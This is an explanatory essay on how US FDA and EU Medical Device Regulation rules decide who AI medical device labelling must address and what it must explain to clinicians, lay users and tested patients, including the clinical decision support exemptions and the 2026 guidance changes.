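# Labelling duties for AI medical devices and the explanation of their outputs to clinicians and patients

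## What device labelling is and what counts as explaining an AI output

Labelling is all the written, printed or graphic information on a medical device or accompanying it. A thermometer needs only some markings and a folded leaflet. Software that checks brain scans for bleeding needs more, because its buyer cannot tell by looking at it what data it was trained on, which patients it works poorly for, or how far to trust a given output. In the United States and the European Union, the manufacturer has to supply such information, mainly in the instructions for use, which describe the device's purpose, proper use, performance, risks and limits. Both legal systems adapt the required content to the reader, so a manufacturer must give a radiologist a different kind of document from the one it gives a person testing themselves at home. It often has no duty to give any information to a patient who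 is being scanned.

### When software is a medical device

Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as quoted in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 explicitly includes software and adds monitoring, prediction and prognosis to the purposes. A program sold to detect pneumonia on X-rays is therefore a device, while a general chatbot that people ask about their cough usually is not. *Generative AI and health misinformation* puts most such public chatbots outside the device rules for this reason.

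Congress narrowed the US definition of a device in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the act excludes software for running a hospital, supporting healthy living unrelated to disease, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excludes some software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. A program that explains its recommendations may therefore fall outside device regulation altogether, including its labelling rules. This exclusion does not cover programs that analyse medical images.

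The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, handles the rest. Its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), defines an AI-enabled device as one with at least one software function that relies on a model. A model here is a mathematical construct that turns new input data into an inference or prediction.

### What the labelling contains

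US law defines labelling as the label on the product and any printed or graphic matter that accompanies it. FDA treats labelling as one part of the user interface, which includes everything the user sees, hears or touches, such as alarms, screens and training. In software, labelling can be hard to distinguish from the rest of the interface. For example, a paragraph explaining how to read a coloured overlay on a scan is labelling, but the overlay itself is another part of the interface.

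FDA recommends that the labelling of an AI-enabled device state that the device uses AI and how, what inputs the model needs, what the output means, and how much of the work the device automates. The labelling should also describe where the model's data came from, how many cases there were, the mix of patients, and how experts settled the correct answer for each case. It should report accuracy with confidence intervals, give separate results for important subgroups, such as patients of different ages or scans from different machines, and state the known limitations. The labelling should suit the intended user's reading level, and a manufacturer may add a model card, a short standard summary of the model's purpose, data, performance and limits. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation. The binding duty is the more general one to provide adequate directions for safe use.

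### Information as a way to control risk

According to FDA, a device can hurt someone if its user lacks information, misunderstands it, or if the information is too unclear for anyone to notice that the device has stopped working as expected. In one of FDA's examples, a model's accuracy differs between subtypes of a disease. Nobody can tell this from the output, so telling the user about the difference is a safety measure.

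Labelling is the weakest kind of safety measure. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, to which FDA refers manufacturers, sets an order of priority. A manufacturer should first look for a design that is safe in itself, then for protective measures such as alarms, and only then turn to information and training. The EU regulation sets the same order.

Suppose a model works only on images from certain scanners. The manufacturer can make the software reject images from other scanners, accept them but show an alert, or print a list of compatible scanners in the instructions. Rejecting the images works even if the technician has never opened the manual, while the printed list works only if someone reads it, understands it, remembers it at the right moment and acts on it.

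Manufacturers of AI devices rely fairly heavily on this weak measure because some faults are hard to fix through design. FDA gives the example of a training set that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. The gap may not be serious enough for a formal warning, but a clinician would want to know about it when the model suggests that diagnosis. Unless the manufacturer collects more cases or stops the model from suggesting the diagnosis, it can only disclose the gap in the labelling. How well the instructions reach their readers therefore affects safety.

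### Three things that go by the name of explanation

People who ask for an AI output to be "explained" may want any of three things. The first is general information about the device's purpose, training data, accuracy and limits. The second is the reasons the device gave one result for one patient. The third is the meaning of that result for the patient, such as how likely the disease now is and what should happen next. Only the reasons and the meaning concern a particular patient, so general information, however complete, does not explain a result.

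A made-up program that checks head scans for bleeding shows how far apart they are. It flags the scan of a 70-year-old woman.

- With general information alone, her doctor has a document saying that the program learned from 40,000 scans and finds nine bleeds in ten. The doctor knows how good the program usually is and has no idea what set it off this time.
- With reasons alone, the screen shows a red patch over the left temple. The doctor knows where to look, but not how often such patches turn out to be nothing.
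- With meaning alone, a message reads that about one flagged scan in three at this hospital shows a bleed, and that a radiologist must read the scan before anyone starts treatment. The doctor can act on that without ever learning what the program saw or how its makers trained it.

#### General information and the measures of accuracy

Most statements of accuracy consist of a few figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the device identifies as having it. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the device identifies as not having it. Positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the condition.

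Patients and researchers often cannot learn from the public record how accurate an authorised device is. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of the 168 such devices that FDA authorised in 2024. Only 49 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, and 26 gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the data. The labelling that hospitals receive may contain more, and sensitivity is not a natural measure for some products, such as software that removes noise from a scan.

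#### Reasons for a single result

A device can give reasons for its output in several forms. A heat map colours the parts of an image that counted most towards the output. Feature weights show how much each input counted, so a risk score might come with a note that age raised it a good deal and blood pressure lowered it slightly. A written rationale states the supposed reasons in sentences. Other programs display similar past cases, or a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the image that would have reversed the result.

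Products on the market have offered much less explanation than this range of methods suggests. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) catalogued 104 products for reading medical images that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. They separated each product's core prediction from anything that supported it, and found that offering no support was the most common approach. Much of this is because 59% of the products were triage software, which moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue and does not mark the image. Products that did support their prediction nearly always did so by showing the finding's location with a box or a heat map. Five described the finding in words such as "round", five gave a measurement, one retrieved similar cases from its training data, and none used counterfactuals.

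Even that count is generous, because a box shows where the software found something but not why it took it for a tumour. If a product's only task is to find lesions, the box is arguably the result and not a reason for it. The catalogue also stops in late 2023, so newer products may offer more. Whether clinicians do better when given such reasons is disputed.

#### The meaning of a result

A patient with a positive result usually wants to know one thing: do I have it? Sensitivity and specificity do not answer that, because the answer also depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. The relation is

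PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where PPV is the positive predictive value and prevalence is the share of tested people who have the condition.

If a device with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease, it will correctly flag 9 of the 10 who are ill and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 who are well. Of the 108 positive results, 9 are right, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. The same device could be used with identical instructions in an emergency department where 20% of those tested have the disease. There, 1,000 tests will produce 180 true positives and 80 false ones, and the positive predictive value will be 69%.

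A manufacturer can therefore report the positive predictive value from its own study, but it cannot give one that holds everywhere. FDA recommends that labelling explain what the model output means and how to use it. Such an explanation can define "high suspicion" in general, but interpreting that result for a particular patient in a particular clinic requires facts the manufacturer does not have.

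Negative results can also mislead. McNamara and colleagues cite an FDA letter reminding health care providers of the intended use of triage software for large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries. The software does not diagnose a blockage and cannot rule one out. The absence of a flag means only that the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue, but it is easy to mistake for a sign that there is no blockage.

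### Three readers

A clinician is a professional who uses the device to care for someone else. A patient-user is a patient who operates the device or acts on its output directly. A tested patient is someone whose data the device analyses when a clinician is the user. The same person can have different roles at different times. A man who checks his blood sugar at home in the morning is a patient-user, and he becomes a tested patient when he has a chest scan that afternoon.

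Other people need information too. Shick, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*, who work at FDA, count caregivers, regulators and payors among those who make decisions with the help of AI devices, and a hospital's technicians have to install the things. But clinician, patient-user and tested patient are the readers between whom the legal duties and the practical difficulties differ most. (US and EU law each have their own test of who counts as a user.)

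Clinicians have training to help them interpret the labelling, and they can compare an output with an examination, a history and other tests. Patients who use a device themselves, such as a home pregnancy test or blood glucose meter, may have only the device and its leaflet. They rely heavily on the labelling because, according to *Evaluating the Safety and Usability of an Over-the-Counter Medical Device*, lay users must be able to diagnose their own condition and judge whether the device is right for them. A patient whom a clinician tests with a device normally sees no labelling, and what they learn about the device, including whether one was used, depends on the clinician and the hospital.

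### How many devices there are, and for whom

The official count comes from FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a public list of AI devices that the agency has authorised for marketing. FDA updated the list on September 4, 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), the news log of its device centre. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, copied the whole updated table and found 1,614 entries, the latest from the end of June. Each entry is one authorisation, so a product can appear again when a new version is authorised. Merging the repeats left 1,195 distinct devices. The list includes 335 authorisations from 2025, compared with 18 from 2016, and FDA does not present it as complete.

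The list does not show how many of these devices are for clinicians and how many are for patients. It has six fields (decision date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code), and none of them records the intended user. Indirect evidence suggests that the instructions for most AI devices on the US market are probably written for clinicians and imaging staff. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries in Alshahrani's count, and patients do not usually interpret their own CT scans. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted the 1,357 entries of January 2026 by function. They put 57.5% under the interpretation of images and signals, which for them includes producing the image, and 28% under decision support, which they define as output meant to inform a clinician's decision. But the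 second group includes heart-rhythm notifications, which can go to either a doctor or the person wearing the sensor. The number of devices whose instructions a patient has to understand alone is unknown.

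## Finding the required reader under US law

FDA's list of AI devices does not record the intended user, so one has to work out from the rules whom a product's labelling must address. The answer depends mainly on whether a lay person can use the product safely without a licensed practitioner. Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device, so labelling law does not apply to it.

### The lay person as the default reader

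Section 502(f)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a device's labelling to carry adequate directions for use. FDA's current regulation, section 801.5 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 801.5), defines these as directions "under which the layman can use a device safely" and for its intended purposes (eCFR, *Labeling*). The default reader of an American device label is therefore an ordinary member of the public, and a manufacturer that wants to write for anyone else needs an exemption.

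The regulation lists omissions that can make directions inadequate: the uses of the device, the dose, the frequency and duration of application, the timing, the route and any preparation. The list dates from 1976 and suits physical devices better than AI, but parts of it still apply. For a heart-rhythm app, frequency means how often to take a recording, and preparation means sitting still with dry fingers. Training data and error rates are not on the list, but FDA brings them in through the general standard of safe use. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA suggests that a manufacturer could meet the duty by giving clear information about the model and its performance.

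Directions must also cover the uses that the manufacturer advertises and those for which people commonly use the device. Under 21 CFR 801.4, intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. FDA can infer that intent from advertising, spoken statements, the product's design or the way the company sells it, not only from the wording on the box. A company that prints "for wellness only" on the package but advertises the app as a way to catch a heart condition has given FDA evidence of a medical purpose. But if doctors use an authorised device for something new, the manufacturer's knowledge of that use does not by itself make it an intended one.

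A small exemption covers devices whose ordinary directions everybody knows (21 CFR 801.116), such as a manual toothbrush, but hardly any AI function is that familiar.

### Prescription devices

The exemption that matters for AI is 21 CFR 801.109. It covers a device that is safe only under the supervision of a practitioner licensed to direct its use, whether because of its potential for harm, the method of using it or the other measures that its use requires. Adequate directions for such a device "cannot be prepared". The premise is that no leaflet, however plainly written, would be good enough. A lay person could learn to run a program that looks for bleeding on a head scan, but could not judge from the flagged scan whether the program was right.

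To use the exemption, the manufacturer must sell the device only to practitioners or on their order, and must put "Rx only" or an equivalent caution on the label. It must also supply the information that licensed practitioners need to use the device safely for every purpose the manufacturer advertises, including indications, hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions. The duty to inform therefore still applies, but the required reader is the practitioner instead of the lay person.

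State law decides who is a practitioner. The regulation names physicians, dentists and veterinarians, and also covers anyone else whose state licence lets them use or order the device. The engineer who connects a radiology program to the hospital's image archive is usually not a practitioner. FDA's draft guidance defines users much more broadly, including technicians, administrators and everyone who interacts with the device during installation, use and maintenance, so a manufacturer that follows it will write for more people than the regulation requires.

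The binding rules require little labelling for prescription devices that patients take home. Under 21 CFR 801.110, a device that a practitioner hands over, or that a seller supplies on prescription, must carry the practitioner's name and address and the directions and cautions in the practitioner's order. FDA's *Labeling Requirements*, a summary of the rules, describes these as the only items required. The regulation adds "if any" after the directions and cautions, so if the order contains none, the device need not carry any. Someone who operates a prescribed wearable heart monitor every day is plainly a patient-user, but this rule does not entitle them to any explanation from the manufacturer. Rules for a particular type of device may require more, because FDA can set special controls, which are binding conditions for all devices of that type and can include labelling.

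### What practitioners already know

A manufacturer may leave information out of the package of a prescription device if practitioners commonly know the directions, hazards and warnings (21 CFR 801.109(c)), which is why a scalpel does not need a manual. The same rule might let a company that sells AI software tell doctors less.

The manual for an AI device that detects bleeds on CT scans could probably leave out very little on the ground that radiologists already know it. It can skip how a CT scan works, what a bleed looks like and why a missed one is dangerous. But radiologists have no common knowledge of facts specific to one model, such as where its training scans came from, how often it misses small bleeds, which scanners it handles poorly and what the last update changed. Often only the manufacturer has these facts, and most of the public summaries that Almarie and colleagues examined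 did not give even the two basic accuracy figures. Even if the general weaknesses of AI are now common knowledge, such as that models do worse on patients unlike those in their training data, a radiologist still needs to know which patients are unusual for this model.

The permission also applies only to the package from which someone dispenses the device, and software that a hospital downloads has no such package. The next paragraph, 801.109(d), applies to any labelling from the manufacturer that gives information for use, inside a package or not. That information must be adequate for safe use by practitioners, with no exception for what they already know. A scalpel maker can avoid this requirement by printing no information for use, but an AI company realistically cannot, because its product comes with a manual or help screens. FDA's draft guidance on AI devices cites paragraph (d) when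 it describes the duty towards practitioners.

A manufacturer that still wants to leave something out of the package can write to the FDA commissioner and ask for an opinion.

### Software that leaves device law

All of this assumes that the product is a device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the act, which Congress added in 2016, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA divides the conditions in the statutory text, available from govinfo, into four criteria, and a program must meet all of them to be excluded. FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets each one.

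Under criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as electrocardiogram (ECG) electrodes, which detect the heart's electrical activity. FDA takes "pattern" to mean repeated or sequential measurements, so a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. An ordinary photograph becomes a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose. Most AI devices on FDA's list are for radiology, so this criterion alone probably keeps most of them under device law.

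Criterion 2 limits the program's inputs. The program must display, analyse or print medical information, which for FDA means roughly what clinicians discuss with each other or with a patient, such as symptoms, diagnoses, test results, discharge summaries and practice guidelines. Well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's relevance to the patient's care. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, but the scan itself does not. A program that analyses the report could therefore meet the criterion while one that analyses the scan fails it, even if both give the same advice about the same patient.

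Under criterion 3, the program must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It can list options, ranked or unranked, but it fails the criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or a directive, or if its maker intends it to replace the professional's judgment. FDA defines the professional broadly, as anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to administer health care. Nurses, pharmacists, clinical social workers and technologists qualify, including some who could not order a prescription device.

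Criterion 4, which concerns explanation, requires that the professional be able to review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that the developer state the software's purpose, intended user and intended patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm and on whose data. The output should also point out what is missing or unexpected in the individual patient's record. FDA makes no exception for complexity or trade secrets. It also warns against giving the reader too much information, and wants the details that matter most for the decision to come first.

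FDA gives examples of two similar programs that it classifies differently. Both search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient's diagnosis, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program, which FDA treats as exempt, gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program, which FDA treats as a device, does not supply the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

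A third example, closer to a typical machine-learning product, is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. FDA considers it a device because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it uses, whether its developer tested it on separate data, or how far the cases varied in breast density and ethnicity. FDA also objects that the doctor cannot find out which variables most influenced the recommendation. That last objection concerns the reasons for a single result, so good general information about the algorithm would not have been enough. A developer that cannot identify what drove its model's output will have trouble meeting criterion 4, however accurate the model is.

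Somewhat oddly, a developer keeps its program exempt from labelling law by giving doctors much of the information that good labelling would contain. If the developer stops providing this information, the program becomes a device and the labelling duties apply.

#### Why software for patients cannot qualify

Software that advises patients does not qualify for this exemption, however well it explains its advice, because criteria 3 and 4 both refer to a health professional. The FDA writes that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and gives the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes.

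There is a reasonable case for treating clinicians and patients differently, because independent review protects people only if the reviewer can spot a bad recommendation, and most patients cannot judge whether a clinical trial applies to them. But the rule also covers tools that raise little of this concern. A program that matches symptoms to a published guideline can be exempt when a nurse uses it but regulated as a device when a patient does, even if both see the same text.

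Wellness apps unrelated to disease are outside device law. Some other apps are legally devices, but FDA uses enforcement discretion, which means that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against them. As a result, the law can require an app's directions to serve a lay reader, such as a patient, even though nobody at FDA checks whether they do.

#### Mixed products and exceptions

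Many products combine several functions, and the exemption applies to each function separately. If one part of a hospital program analyses scans and another looks up treatment guidelines, FDA may regulate only the scan analysis, although it may consider how the guideline lookup affects that analysis. The doctor may see both functions on one screen, with device labelling for only one of them.

Section 520(o)(3) also allows the government to bring exempt decision-support software back under device law if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government must publish the finding and its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and issue a final order. The factors it must consider include the intended user and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

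### What changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 decision-support guidance with a revised version on January 6, 2026, and corrected two pages later that month. The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but two law firms described a smaller change. Covington's note to clients, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), found no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental.

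The main change is that FDA now exercises enforcement discretion for programs that offer a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets all the other criteria. Its examples include software that suggests a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. In 2022, FDA had read the statute's plural "recommendations" to mean that an exempt program had to offer a list of options, so developers had to supply alternatives even where only one course was medically sensible.

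FDA did not change its reading of the statute, so these programs are still legally devices. This leaves developers less secure than an exemption would, because an agency can withdraw its discretion more easily than Congress can amend a statute. Covington also points out that FDA does not explain how developers should decide when a single option is clinically appropriate.

In 2022 FDA excluded time-critical software under criterion 3, and critics objected that the statute has no such condition. FDA has now moved this exclusion to criterion 4, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The practical result is the same. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can benefit from the new discretion, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device that FDA will oversee. FDA has not stated a cut-off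 between the two.

The new placement does strengthen the argument, because any real review requires time to think. FDA ties it to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which it expects to grow under time pressure. It cites only one source for this, a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings. That is thin evidence for a rule covering uses from stroke alerts to sepsis alarms, though the simpler point that review takes time does not depend on it.

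The guidance contains almost nothing new about consumer tools. According to Covington, FDA's drafts before 2022 proposed enforcement discretion for some decision support aimed at consumers. FDA dropped the proposal from the 2022 version and did not restore it in 2026. Makers of symptom checkers and health chatbots have to rely on FDA's older policies for mobile apps and wellness products, which the agency said it would update as such software develops. Covington also says the guidance does not address AI, which is nearly right. FDA mentions AI techniques only in passing, as one of several methods that a developer might have to describe to a doctor.

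### When a patient counts as a user

Under the rules so far, the required reader depends on the kind of product. In its draft guidance of January 2025, FDA adds a test based on what the patient does. Patients and caregivers count as users if they will operate the device, interpret its outcome or make decisions based on that outcome, even if they are not the only users or the main operators. If a device is intended for patients or caregivers, FDA recommends giving them separate material, written at a suitable reading level, that covers the device's instructions, purpose, risks and limitations. A manufacturer that supplies no such material should explain how patients will understand the device, including how they will decide whether to use it and what to do with its output.

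This would help the person with the prescribed heart monitor, who under the retail rule gets only what the doctor wrote. They operate the device and, if its app shows them results, interpret those too, and the draft's test is the same whether or not the device is prescribed.

The last part of the test, making decisions based on the outcome, is harder to limit. Suppose that software marks a lump on a man's lung scan. A radiologist agrees and writes a report, a surgeon recommends an operation, and the man consents. The software's output contributed to his decision, but it is unclear whether that makes him a user.

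Taken literally, the words cover him and nearly every other adult whose scan an AI program reads, because patients normally have to agree to treatment. Almost no one would be left in the category of tested patient, and manufacturers of hospital software would have to provide a patient leaflet for products that patients never see. FDA is unlikely to have meant to do this in one sentence near the end of a section on labelling.

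The man is probably not a user, because the context favours a narrower reading. The paragraph opens with devices "intended for use by patients or caregivers", which doesn't describe his lung software. Elsewhere in the draft, FDA asks the manufacturer to describe its intended users and the training it expects them to have, which makes little sense if everyone with a scan is a user. Arguably, the man also relied on the radiologist's report and the surgeon's advice rather than the software, whose output went only to the radiologist.

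The opening words leave some cases unresolved because the test appears to be FDA's way of deciding when a device is intended for patients. The reasoning is circular if the test applies only to devices intended for patients, and a device is intended for patients only if a patient counts as a user. The hard cases are those in which the patient sees the output. For example, a cardiologist might show a patient the software's colour map of her arteries while they discuss whether to operate. She interprets the outcome, with help, and bases her decision partly on it.

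FDA's other guidance suggests the opposite for a similar case. One of the programs it lists as ones that may benefit from the single-recommendation policy estimates the risk of death and complications after a lung transplant. The program is intended partly for shared decision-making between doctor and patient, so the patient will presumably hear the estimates and act on them. FDA still treats it as software for professionals because a professional reviews the output. FDA has not said whether the same approach applies to the draft's test. If it does, a patient who receives the output through a doctor is not a user.

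The legal weight of the test is slight in any case. The draft bears the words "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would contain only recommendations, which a manufacturer could replace with another approach that satisfies the law. The binding regulation for prescription devices requires information for practitioners. (A separate doctrine of the US courts, the learned intermediary doctrine, also generally lets a manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient.)

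FDA was also slow to finish the draft. It was not among the top final topics in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, and *FDA's Roadmap for Guidance Documents 2026*, by the testing and certification organisation NSF, placed it on the lower-priority B-list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that on October 1, 2026, FDA made finalising the draft a top priority for fiscal 2027, alongside a first draft of guidance on generative AI. FDA (2026) had asked for comments on generative AI in August. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and its definition of users could change before FDA finalises it.

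### From product to reader

For a given product, the rules reduce to a short sequence.

1. Does the product have a medical purpose, and does it fall outside the statutory exclusions? If not, device labelling law names no reader.
2. Can a lay person use it safely without a practitioner's supervision? If so, the directions must work for a lay person. If not, it is a prescription device and the information must work for a licensed practitioner.
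3. Will a patient operate it, interpret its outcome or decide on the basis of that outcome? If so, the draft guidance recommends material for patients too, even for a prescription device.
4. Do special controls for this type of device add anything?

A radiology triage tool that flags suspected strokes is a device at the first step because it analyses images, which fails criterion 1. It would also fail criterion 4 because its use is urgent. A lay person cannot judge a flagged scan, so the tool is a prescription device and its maker writes the labelling for the practitioner, in practice a radiologist or stroke doctor. The patient does not operate the tool or see its output, and is not a user on the narrower reading of the draft.

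For a consumer heart-rhythm app, the result is nearly the opposite. The app analyses an ECG, which is a pattern, and addresses a patient, so it fails criteria 1 and 3. Softening the message would not help the company, because FDA treats software as a device even if it only finds a possible irregularity in five successive heartbeat intervals and recommends further testing. If the company sells the app over the counter, a lay person must be able to use it safely from the directions alone, including knowing what to do when the app finds nothing. If the company sells the same algorithm on prescription, the binding duty shifts to the practitioner, and the wearer's claim to an explanation depends largely on the doctor's order and a draft.

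The treatment recommender for doctors may or may not be a device under the first step. It is not a device if it reads diagnoses and test results from the record, ranks several approved drugs for a condition that is not urgent, and shows the doctor the studies behind the ranking and how they fit the patient. It then has no required reader under labelling law, although its developer must keep giving the doctor this information to stay exempt. If the developer withholds the studies, the software becomes a device, most likely a prescription one with the doctor as reader. Adding the analysis of a brain scan would have the same effect. A version that gives the recommendations straight to patients is a device however good its explanations are, and step 2 determines whether the developer must write its directions for the patient or for a practitioner.

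## Finding the required reader under EU law

EU law has no default reader, unlike US law, which starts from the lay person and then makes exceptions. The manufacturer decides whom the device is for, names those people in the instructions, and has to write for them. The AI Act of 2024 adds another reader, the organisation that uses an AI system. Its rules on instructions do not yet apply to medical devices, and a pending reform could prevent them from ever applying directly.

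### Users and lay persons

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) defines a user as "any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device". It defines a lay person as an individual without formal education in a relevant field of healthcare or medical discipline. It does not define "healthcare professional", so the line between the two kinds of user depends on the definition of a lay person.

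Whether someone is a lay person depends on education, not illness. A cardiologist who wears a heart monitor after her own operation is a patient but not a lay person. A receptionist who types symptoms into a hospital's triage program is, on a literal reading, a lay person even though she is at work. The word "relevant" leaves some cases in doubt, such as a physiotherapist using an app that assesses moles.

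In practice, the manufacturer largely determines who the required reader is, because its instructions must state the device's purpose and, as appropriate, the intended users. But it cannot simply choose whichever reader is easier to write for, because the intended purpose also depends on promotional material and sales statements. A company that writes "for cardiologists" in the manual but advertises to the general public will have trouble arguing that it meant the device only for cardiologists.

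A doctor's prescription does not change who the required reader is. The regulation leaves it to national law whether some devices need a prescription, and the information duties are the same either way. The person with the prescribed heart monitor is therefore better placed than under the binding US rule, which may entitle them only to what the doctor wrote in the order. If the manufacturer intends the wearer to operate the monitor, the wearer is a user, normally a lay user.

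A developer also cannot avoid EU device law by explaining its software's advice to doctors, although this is sometimes possible in the US. A program that ranks drugs for an individual patient has a medical purpose, so it is a device even if it shows the doctor every study behind the ranking. Its instructions must therefore suit the doctor.

Patients whose data a clinician's device analyses are probably not users. The regulation often mentions the patient separately, for example when it prohibits claims that may mislead "the user or the patient". Adding "patient" would achieve little if everyone whose scan a program analyses were already a user. The man with the lump on his lung scan, whose status under FDA's draft was debatable, is fairly clearly outside the EU definition of a user, because it is the radiologist who uses the software.

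### Instructions that suit the user

The main information duties are in section 23 of Annex I. The manufacturer must supply any safety and performance information relevant to the user "or any other person, as appropriate". The format, content and location of the instructions must suit the intended users' "technical knowledge, experience, education or training", and the wording must be readily understandable to them. This rule is binding, whereas FDA only recommends that labelling match the user's reading level.

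The instructions must cover the device's purpose, its intended patients, its performance, its remaining risks and any special training users need. If the device measures something, they must state the claimed accuracy. Unlike FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, the list does not mention training data or separate results for subgroups. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of member state representatives and chaired by the Commission, acknowledges in its guidance *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

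The general wording still covers some of these risks. If a program that looks for bleeding on head scans misses more bleeds in children, and the manufacturer cannot fix this, a risk remains. If the manufacturer has to tell users about a remaining risk, it must present that risk as a limitation, contraindication, precaution or warning. A duty to say how many hospitals the training scans came from is harder to derive from the general wording.

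Devices in the two lowest risk classes, I and IIa, need no instructions if people can use them safely without any. Much AI software is in class IIa, so it could qualify for this exemption. But a radiologist cannot use a model safely without the facts specific to it, which also limits the American exception for common knowledge.

If the manufacturer has a website, it must keep the safety and performance information up to date there. A patient may therefore be able to find the instructions for the program that analysed her scan if she knows its name, but they will be written for radiologists.

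#### The language rule

Article 10(11) requires the information to be in the official EU language or languages chosen by the member state where the device reaches the user or patient. A manufacturer that sells an app throughout the EU may have to translate its explanation of false alarms into more than 20 languages, and a poor translation can undo careful wording. The label's particulars must also be clearly comprehensible to the intended user or patient.

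Member states differ in which languages they accept, and some allow English for devices that only professionals use. A radiologist may therefore work from an English manual in a country where a home user is entitled to a translation. But the rule does not depend on which languages an individual reads, so someone in Germany who reads only Turkish has no right under it to Turkish instructions.

### Extra duties for lay users

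Section 22 of Annex I applies when the manufacturer intends lay persons to use the device. The device must work properly given their skills and means and the foreseeable variation in their technique and surroundings. The instructions must be easy for them to understand and apply. The manufacturer must also reduce as far as possible the risk that users will mishandle the device or misinterpret its results.

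For a heart-rhythm app, this means planning for someone who takes a recording on a bus with cold hands. Where appropriate, the device must let users check that it will work as intended and warn them if it has failed to produce a valid result. An app that cannot read a noisy signal should therefore tell users that there is no result, because they could easily mistake a blank screen for a normal one.

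Much of section 22 concerns design, because manufacturers should turn to information last. Under section 23.4(w), instructions for lay users must explain when to consult a healthcare professional. For an AI device, this instruction matters most when the result is reassuring, because a person with chest pain may otherwise stay at home after the app finds a normal rhythm. The regulation does not prescribe a reading age for any of this text.

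A further rule applies to devices that deliver energy or substances, such as an insulin pump with an AI function. The operating instructions and settings shown on the device must be understandable to the user and, as appropriate, the patient.

### Information that the clinician passes on

The manufacturer must provide information for the tested patient, even though the patient is not a user. The instructions must list remaining risks and undesirable side effects, "including information to be conveyed to the patient in this regard" (section 23.4(g)). Where relevant, the information must also allow the user to brief the patient about warnings, precautions and limits on use (section 23.4(s)).

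The manufacturer therefore writes to the clinician, who is expected to talk to the patient. For a program that looks for lung nodules, the manual might advise radiologists to tell patients that the program does not check the rest of the chest. This information would be useful but general. The duty does not cover why a patient received a particular result or what it means for them.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to a diagnostic program. The provisions suit an implant, which can have side effects that a surgeon should mention beforehand. A software company could argue that its product never touches the patient and that the radiologist deals with its errors, so there are no remaining risks to tell the patient about. The counterargument is that the patient bears the remaining risk of a missed cancer.

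### The two-part summary

The summary of safety and clinical performance is the clearest case of tiered disclosure in EU device law. Article 32 requires one for every implantable device and every device in class III, the highest risk class, except custom-made and investigational devices. The manufacturer must write it so that it is clear to the intended user and, if relevant, to the patient. It covers the device's purpose, the alternatives to it, the clinical evidence, the remaining risks and the training users should have. A notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale, checks the summary, which then goes into Eudamed, the EU's public device database.

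The division into parts for healthcare professionals and patients comes from the template in the Coordination Group's guidance (MDCG 2019-9). The group considers the patient part relevant mainly for implants that come with an implant card and for class III devices that patients use themselves. Both parts describe the same evidence, and professionals and patients can look up either one.

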